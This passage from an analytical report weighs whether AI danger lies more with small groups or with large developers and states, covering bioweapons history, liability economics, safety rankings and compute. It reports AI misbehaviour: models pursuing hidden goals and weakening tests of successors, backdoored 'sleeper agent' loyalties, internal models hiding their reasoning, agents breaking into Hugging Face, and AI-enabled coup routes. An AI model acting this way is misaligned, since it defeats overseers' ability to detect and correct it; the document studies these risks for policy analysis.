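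Puri's evidence about harm comes from a simulation. He took past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, broke each into steps, and measured how much compute a model with under 30 billion parameters would need to produce the same material. Ten V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would be enough for every campaign he examined. Together they have about as much computing power as one or two H100s, and he says someone could buy them on eBay for thousands of dollars.

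The simulation counts the compute needed to produce the material and doesn't test whether the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but he expects that they soon will be if they aren't already. Rationing compute wouldn't help against such campaigns because, by his figures, a single ordinary biomedical experiment uses enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of fake posts or images.

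### What small groups and states achieved with biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder case for the relative view, because a better model may not give defenders a remedy in time. Puri suggests that using AI to design and deploy a bioweapon may be much easier than using it to make and distribute a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but the first fully tested vaccine didn't receive authorisation until that December, after about 1.5 million recorded deaths. A frontier model might shorten the design stage, but factories would still have to make the doses and nurses would have to give them.

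Before AI, the main protection was that few people could make such a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make one in the early 1990s. It had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and members with scientific training. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths, partly because the anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless strain. The cult did make sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

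The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from the 1920s until its collapse. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people and could produce enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 an accident at one of its military plants, in Sverdlovsk, released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, more than all of Aum's deliberate biological attacks killed.

The Soviet programme had more people than Aum, but it also had more time and better laboratories, and it didn't have to hide from its own police, so this comparison is weak evidence that only large organisations are dangerous. A large staff isn't always necessary, either. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. He had skills and access to materials that Aum lacked. If skill was the main obstacle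 for Aum, AI could bring small groups much closer to a working weapon.

AI lowers part of that obstacle. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of Aum's mistakes. However, making a weapon and spreading it is much harder than succeeding at one laboratory task. A model can't provide a dangerous organism or years of laboratory practice, and a group that asks suppliers for unusual materials may attract attention.

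The absolute view fits this danger better than it fits hacking, because a procedure that works will keep working even if somebody else has a better model. In spring 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year in biology, as they do on general tests and in hacking, that buffer has now run out.

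Defenders can still make an attack harder without having the better model. Toner's examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, which could be ready before the next one is identified. These measures take years to build, and an attack with a new pathogen might still get past them. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, described rogue actors' use of AI to develop biological weapons as an emerging risk, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

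### Narrow biological models

Some biological models are so cheap to train that it hardly matters if a developer is behind the frontier in general-purpose AI. For example, training the protein model AlphaFold would take about 111 hours on one H100 at 25% utilisation, which would cost about $250 to rent. DeepMind's experiments cost far more, and the model learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. But a small group repeating a published method can start from the same public data, and getting enough computing power would be its smallest obstacle.

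Other models in this field take much more computing power to train. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule, its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the most that 300 chips could do in nine months. To make misuse harder, its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. But they also published the weights, so someone with suitable data could try to add the missing knowledge through further training, at a fraction of the original cost.

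A small company has shown that a narrow model can suggest dangerous substances. In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American firm that designs drugs, tested whether its software could be misused. In less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, including a known nerve agent. The company made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the new ones are as toxic as predicted.

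Having a better model than an attacker in the same field may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. They add that in a field with little room left for improvement, safety depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

Narrow models mostly help people who are already experts, because someone has to choose the right question, judge the answer and make the substance. A general-purpose model can help a beginner with some of this, and an AI agent could run the specialised software itself. A group might therefore combine a cheap biological model with a downloaded general-purpose one, and neither would have to be at the frontier.

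## Do large developers take more care than small ones?

The harm a small group does with a capable model depends partly on how carefully it tests, secures and monitors what it runs. Large developers have more money for this and more to lose if something goes wrong. But they also run more complicated systems and compete with each other.

### What a developer stands to lose

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm. But it can't pay more than it owns, and economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover what a court ordered it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. An accident can cost the company at most $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend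 too little on safety.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of a firm's precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the damage an accident does. The best level of precaution for society minimises

x + p(x) × L

A firm whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y. If it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe does $1 billion of damage, that its chance is 1% without precautions, and that each $1 million of precautions halves the chance:

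| Firm's assets | Spending on precautions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 1% |
| $200 million | $0.5 million | 0.72% |
| $500 million | $1.8 million | 0.29% |
| $1 billion or more | $2.8 million | 0.14% |

Firms with less than $144 million spend nothing on precautions, because the first dollar would reduce their expected loss by less than a dollar. Few small groups own that much. Mirendil, which has raised $1.2 billion, would behave like a large firm in this example despite its small staff.

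If the damage were $1 trillion, even a company with $100 billion would be judgment-proof. It would still take far more care than a small group, but it would accept a chance of catastrophe ten times as high as is best for society. Liability cannot deter developers from causing human extinction, because no court would be left to award damages.

The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took due care owes nothing, which gives firms with modest assets a stronger reason to meet that standard. In the example, any firm with more than about $370 million in assets would then take full care. Courts would first have to decide what due care means for an AI developer.

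Insurance could make up for a small firm's lack of assets, but such firms have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can make insurance compulsory, and insurers can then charge careful firms less. After Michigan closed its state fund for leaking underground fuel tanks and owners had to buy commercial cover, the number of leaking tanks fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. But Shavell points out that insurance may make firms less careful if the insurer can't see what they do, and an insurer would find it harder to judge an AI developer's precautions than to inspect a tank.

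### Small firms in hazardous industries

There is some evidence that companies respond to liability by moving dangerous work into smaller firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied how small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when the law began to expose companies to more claims over long-term harm to workers' health. Small firms entered the riskiest industries at an especially high rate. Ringleb and Wiggins infer that large companies were shedding hazardous tasks to protect their assets. An AI company could do the same by funding a startup to run its riskiest experiments, since a shareholder normally can't lose more than its investment.

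Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared chemical spills in US states with and without strict liability for cleaning up toxic sites, using spills that companies reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 onwards. In the strict-liability states, small firms appeared to cause a disproportionate number of the spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. For some other chemicals, such as halogenated solvents, strict liability made no detectable difference. The records rarely named the firm responsible, so Alberini and Austin inferred the effect of size from the mix of firms in each state. A later analysis, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found that strict liability reduced spills overall but affected small and large firms differently. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, though the number of small firms had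 not clearly grown.

Economic theory also does not always predict that richer firms take more care. Alberini and Austin describe a model by Beard in which the damage from an accident varies at random and bankruptcy limits what the firm pays. A firm that might go bankrupt could lose some of its precaution money anyway, so precautions effectively cost it less. A wealthy firm may therefore take no more care than a poor one. In another model, by Larson, care reliably rises with wealth only in industries where any accident would destroy the firm. That condition might fit an AI catastrophe fairly well, but not the lesser accidents that developers have had so far.

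### What money can buy

Many precautions take about the same amount of work whatever the developer's size. Having one person watch a system at all hours takes about five employees, allowing for weekends and holidays. That is 25% of a 20-person group but 0.25% of Anthropic's workforce. Designing tests for dangerous abilities and protecting a model's weights from theft also take a similar amount of work at any size, though a group whose model is already free to download doesn't need to protect its weights.

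Safety research also needs chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from a developer that gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. That 5% is 15 chips for a developer with 300, and the equivalent of 60,000 H100s for one with the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

A large developer can also move compute from serving customers to safety research without slowing the rest of its work. In one of Gan's scenarios, doing this and putting most of the effort in early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Both percentages follow from assumptions about the risk and are not estimates of it. A group without customers would have to take the compute from its capability research and fall further behind.

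### Accidents in large organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned for, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered an indicator light, and operators didn't notice that an important valve was closed. Part of the reactor's core melted. Perrow thought extra safety devices might not help, since each is one more part that can interact with the others.

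A rival school, high-reliability theory, began in the 1980s when researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations to learn why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. The people there investigated near misses as seriously as accidents, reported their own mistakes and trained constantly. In an emergency, they let whoever knew most make the decision, regardless of rank. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do this and also enforce the strict central rules that tightly coupled systems need. Carrier crews seemed to manage it by switching between the two. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow.

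A large AI developer resembles the systems Perrow described. It may run thousands of agents that share code, have access to the same internal computers, and act faster than people can follow. A group with one model on two servers has far fewer parts that can interact. But the organisations with the best safety records are also large, because they need spare staff and money for training that has no immediate benefit.

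AI companies also lack the repetition and the freedom from competition that those organisations have. A carrier crew performs the same operations thousands of times, while a frontier developer replaces its AI model every few months. AI developers can lose business to a rival when they delay a release, a risk air traffic controllers don't face when they delay a plane. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), all the competitors end up as reckless as the most reckless one wants to be.

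Accidents also happen without pressure from rivals. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers warned that its seals worked badly in the cold, and all seven people on board died. The space race was largely over, but managers wanted to keep to the launch schedule. Small teams make simpler mistakes. In 2019, when OpenAI was far smaller than it is now, its researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. While they slept, the model learned to write the most offensive text it could. Nobody was hurt, because the model could only write text.

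### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

A larger budget buys more safety work, but it also buys a more capable model, which may be harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete to build an AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

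safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are the developer's skill at each task, while α and β measure how strongly the results respond to extra compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. "Safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning the contest is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every developer.

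If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the developer start with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. It then gets 16 times as much compute:

| θ | Effect on safety | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | 94.7% |
| 1 | No change | 90% |
| 1.5 | Halves | 81.8% |

The break-even point is θ = α ÷ β. Above it, a growing developer has to move a larger share of its compute into safety just to keep the risk constant. For identical competing developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute reduces the risk if θ is above the break-even point and increases it if θ is below.

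There is little evidence about θ for real systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which, as language models got bigger, they became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates, which suggests that θ is low. But that study was about how chatbots answer questions, and controlling an agent that can break into networks may be harder.

If a large subsidy makes compute cheaper for only one developer, the others have almost no chance of winning. The leader can then stop worrying about performance and use its extra compute for safety, so the chance of disaster falls towards zero. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because the favoured developer still has to compete and uses much of the extra compute to try to win.

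The effect of a limited subsidy on risk depends on who receives it. If θ is high, subsidising the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than subsidising a weaker rival, though at the highest values of θ it is safest to subsidise nobody. Developers may instead differ in how hard they think safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the developer that thinks safety is harder reduces the risk when the disagreement is large, but often increases it when the disagreement is small.

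Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. In their model, developers can't enter or leave the contest, and a better system earns the winner nothing extra. A company that profits from every improvement would have a reason to keep pushing performance even without a rival. The risk in the model also falls only when one developer has a very large lead, and no developer seems to have one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using roughly similar amounts of computing power at the end of 2025.

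### How AI companies score

The broadest comparison of AI developers' precautions is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, safety research and protection for whistleblowers. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3. The table also includes scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of 2025.

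| Company | July 2026 grade | July 2026 score | December 2025 score | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | 1.6 million |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1 million |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | no comparable estimate |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | no comparable estimate |
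| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.6 million |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | no comparable estimate |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | no comparable estimate |

The three companies with the most computing power have the three highest scores, which fits the view that larger developers take more care. Other measures of size fit that view less well. Meta has many times more staff than Anthropic but scored half as high. The cloud business of Alibaba, one of the world's largest internet companies, scored the same as the much smaller Z.ai. xAI has one of the largest data centres in the world and could easily pay for a meaningful safety team, but the reviewers found no evidence of one.

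Even the best scores are low. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some cited competitors as a reason.

The index probably favours large companies somewhat, because reviewers worked mainly from public documents and a company with a policy department can publish more of them. Outsiders have trouble telling a careless company from a secretive one, and four of the five companies at the bottom didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies claim or measure how well they protect their models from theft.

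Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, but it refused none of the hazardous tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

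The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, got more mixed results. GLM-5.2 helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to trick or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong. Z.ai may therefore have had less reason to train the model to refuse.

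### Counting incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Someone could take this as a sign that the largest developers are the least careful, or that they are the most honest. The number of published cases depends on several things at once:

published cases = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share published

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large company's agents do a million tasks a day and cause one serious incident in every ten million tasks. If the company notices and publishes every incident, it will report about 37 a year. A small group's agents do 1,000 tasks a day and cause ten times as many serious incidents per task. The group will have roughly one incident every three years, which it may not notice or publish.

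A small group's clean record is also weak evidence of care. If its agents complete 365,000 tasks in a year without an incident, its true incident rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about one in 120,000 tasks, which is about 80 times the large company's rate.

A count of 19 incidents can't show whether OpenAI is more or less careful than other developers without the number of tasks its agents performed and similar figures from those developers. Chemical companies in Alberini and Austin's data had a legal duty to report spills above a certain size, which makes their records easier to compare. The total number of incidents still matters to people outside the company, because a developer with a low rate of incidents and an enormous number of agents can do more harm than a careless group with a few. The larger developer's agents may also be more capable, which would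 make each failure more serious. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, whereas a weaker agent might have tried and failed.

### Size, country and release policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a lot in common besides their size. All three are American or American-owned, keep their best models closed, and are at or near the frontier. Any of these could explain why they score higher than the others, and nine companies are too few for a statistical analysis to separate the causes.

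xAI is American and has more computing power than most developers, but it got an F, so resources and being based in the United States are not enough for a good score. The difference in size between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which are both Chinese, did not affect their scores. Their nationality may have, because the reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation and not the companies' own leadership on safety. Still, the lowest score went to Mistral, which is French.

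Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai was still the same kind of company as a few months earlier, so it took more care either because its model had become more dangerous or because more people were watching. Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their best hacking models to organisations that register.

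All nine companies are far larger than a group with a few dozen staff and a few hundred chips, and no comparable index grades groups that small. Some small groups may be very careful, especially those founded out of concern about AI risk. For now, the closest thing to evidence about them is the record of small chemical firms.

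## Why do some place the main danger in the largest firms and states?

The AI companies with the best safety grades also have some of the strongest models and the most chips. If the danger from a model grows faster than its developer's precautions, the most careful developers could still be the most dangerous. People who see the largest developers as the main danger often begin their argument with what happens inside a company before it releases a new model.

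### The months before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, only the company's staff and some invited testers could use what was probably the most capable language model in the world. A small developer also tests its models before releasing them, but by then other people usually have better ones.

The difference between internal and public models now seems large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models internal.

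A model can do harm without being released, as when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how internal use differs from public use. Staff may use a version configured differently, for example with fewer safeguards. It may have access to the company's code and computers, and staff give it high-stakes work such as research on the next model. When a public model goes wrong, customers and journalists notice and the company often fixes it, but nobody outside sees the faults of an internal model. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a model.

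*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is devoted to this danger. Apollo Research's *Our current governance efforts* calls the area neglected. The 2025 report focuses on two scenarios. In one, a company lets a model do much of its AI research without noticing that the model has a goal nobody intended. Since the model helps write the code that trains and tests its successor, it can pass the goal on or weaken the tests. Each new model does more of the research, and people check a smaller share of it. In the other, the model does what its owners want. The company automates its research and pulls far ahead, and by the time governments notice, it has more power than anyone can check.

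Parts of the first scenario are already happening. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic says it does not expect that Claude could safely build frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

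The usual reply, which has a lot of merit, is that large developers are few and easy to find, so governments can inspect them. Satellites can photograph a gigawatt data centre, and a government could send inspectors to a dozen companies but could hardly send them to ten thousand small groups. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei proposed such oversight on November 30. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, regulators could block either step, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.

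Until something like this becomes law, outsiders can see the buildings but not the work inside them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of internal use, but it doesn't require anyone else to check those assessments. Inspectors also need deep access to the model. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed.

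The companies have taken some steps themselves. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January and will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Companies can reverse such steps as easily as they took them, and several have already weakened their promises to pause.

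### Ten thousand agents at once

A large developer also has the chips to run its best model thousands of times over. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

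Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. Suppose a group with 300 chips had the same weights. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its model, but if each copy needs sixteen H100s, as with Amazon's Ergo, the group can run 18 copies. One copy can serve several agents at once, but the number is limited because the memory left after loading the weights has to hold the text each agent is working on.

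| Agents per copy | Agents on 300 chips | Time for 880,000 agent-hours | H100s for 10,000 agents | Rent for 88 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5.6 years | 160,000 | $32 million |
| 20 | 360 | 102 days | 8,000 | $1.6 million |
| 100 | 1,800 | 20 days | 1,600 | $320,000 |

In the middle row, the group could finish three or four projects of this size in a year. OpenAI, with the computing power it used at the end of 2025, could run about 200 of them at once. But a startup with a few million dollars could also rent 8,000 chips for four days if a cloud company had them available, so a large developer's lasting advantage is that it can do this every day.

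Speed matters a great deal in an attack, and a developer that can run more agents can attack many targets faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated company network took 15.4 hours. If one agent is enough for each target, 10,000 agents could attack 10,000 such networks within a day. A group with 360 agents would need about 18 days, and the later targets would have time to hear about the earlier attacks.

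For AI research, the advantage depends on how well agents can divide the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up from n agents when a share s of the work has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If OpenAI gave a tenth of its chips to agents, it could run about 210,000 of them, nearly 600 times as many as the small group. If 1% of the work had to be done in sequence, OpenAI's agents would be 100 times as fast as a single agent, and the small group's would be 78 times as fast. If only 0.01% had to be done in sequence, OpenAI's agents would be about 9,500 times as fast as a single agent, and the small group's about 350 times. Searching for a proof divides well because agents can try thousands of ideas separately. AI research divides less well because agents often have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. A large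 developer can also shorten that wait by running each experiment on more chips, but the small group has none to spare because its agents are using them all.

Defenders of large developers answer that these agents can also protect people. The company with the most agents can find software flaws first and stop attacks by weaker models, as Mozilla tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. This argument holds when the attacker is an outsider with an older model, but not when the danger is the strongest model itself or the people who own it, because nobody has a stronger one to use against them. The company then has to monitor its best model with weaker models and people, and Mills' sources said that some internal models hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

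Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, hopes that monitoring and well-aligned AI systems can keep misaligned ones from endangering the world. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, even Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. Rival companies might provide that defence instead, since the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But a lead of a few months would matter much more if one company's agents had begun to speed up its research.

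### How a few people could seize power

A coup needs a lot of helpers. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work, which could let "a small group" seize power. The group it has in mind is a few people at the top of a large organisation.

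Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it (these numbers are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82%. Real officials watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plot is still much easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people.

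Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could help plotters, assuming the systems surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

In the simplest case, a president or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will refuse only if its developers trained it to, and the leader may be able to have that training changed. This need not look like a plot at first, because replacing staff with AI also saves money.

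Someone at an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally but serve that person's interests when an opportunity comes. The company could then sell the model to the army and to government departments, whose tests might find nothing wrong. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment led by Anthropic, provides some evidence that this could work. Researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A small developer could also hide a loyalty in an open-weight model, but would then have to persuade an army to adopt it.

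The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. One project may get far ahead of all the others, and a few senior people within it may control what its best model does. They could use the model to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade officials and break into networks, while everyone else, including most of their own staff, uses much weaker models. The number of AI agents they can run matters most here, because it could give a handful of people the equivalent of a very large and obedient workforce.

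Wiblin (2025), in *AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, lists the forms a takeover might take. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, or a private organisation could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons. An elected leader could use AI to gradually dismantle courts and other checks. Building a private army looks the hardest, because it requires factories and materials that are difficult to hide. The gradual route needs no new weapons but is open only to someone who already governs. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a takeover.

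All this depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, and on governments letting it do important jobs without people. The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters couldn't use people to control it.

Large organisations have internal checks that a three-person team lacks, including boards, lawyers and staff who can speak out, as AI company staff have done. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that more senior employees generally worry more about AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). After the warnings about unreleased models in November, Representative Greg Casar said that the public should hear directly from the employees concerned, according to IBTimes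 UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

These checks may fail when they matter most. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had more power than the board, but they used it to keep the chief executive. They also lose that power as AI agents take over their work, because the company needs them less. Employees also can't report a secret loyalty they don't know about. And a company that listens to its staff may still fear losing to a rival. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers describe a race they can't safely slow on their own.

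Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and to share frontier systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that a loyalty hidden in one company's model wouldn't affect all those systems. Sharing also adds risk, because every additional user is another possible source of misuse or theft. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the same disagreement among AI companies in Washington, where some think spreading powerful AI makes it safer and others think it should be contained.

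### What states can do that companies can't

A state can make its work secret by law. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it as vice president and learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. Most of the workers didn't know what they were building. This makes it harder to rely on whistleblowers, since a large organisation can divide a project so finely that few people know enough to object, and a state can prosecute those who speak out.

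States also have armies, so they are mostly the ones who could replace soldiers with AI. Amodei has said that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. But these weapons would also replace soldiers who are reluctant to carry out orders, like those who helped save South Korea's parliament. A government might avoid this problem by training its military AI to refuse illegal orders, but the government itself would decide how to train it.

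Few states have enough chips to train a frontier model themselves, but a government can try to compel a company that has such a model. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to put government orders first, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The US government's order of June 2026, which made Anthropic cut off foreign users, shows how quickly such powers can take effect.

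Companies sometimes resist government demands. US agencies have used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and The Express Tribune (2026) reports disagreements with Anthropic over how far the government may direct Claude's use. Amodei says that Anthropic refused to let its models control autonomous weapons even in the face of legal sanctions, and that no other AI company did the same. If he is right about the other companies, the refusal was a weak check on the government, which could go to a competitor.

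States face little outside regulation. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty can be hard to enforce without inspections. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

A state with the best models could use them both to protect its citizens from hackers and to watch those citizens. Elections, courts and legislatures restrain democratic governments, and no AI company has comparable checks, but legislators can't oversee a programme they haven't heard of, and courts need officials who will carry out their rulings. The danger is therefore greatest in a state that already has weak courts or a leader who wants to weaken them. A single national project would also give one authority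 control over the chips, the army and what is kept secret.

### The dispute of November 2026

So far the danger has come from AI that escapes control or from people who misuse it. In November 2026 AI leaders argued about whether people might give up control willingly.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture at Harvard that much of the industry expects AI to take over running companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects this outcome. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote on November 22, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

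*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) connected Wang's and Altman's remarks to Anthropic, though neither of them named the company. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions said that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted a February interview in which Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. The argument for this view is that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to use it leads to avoidable deaths.

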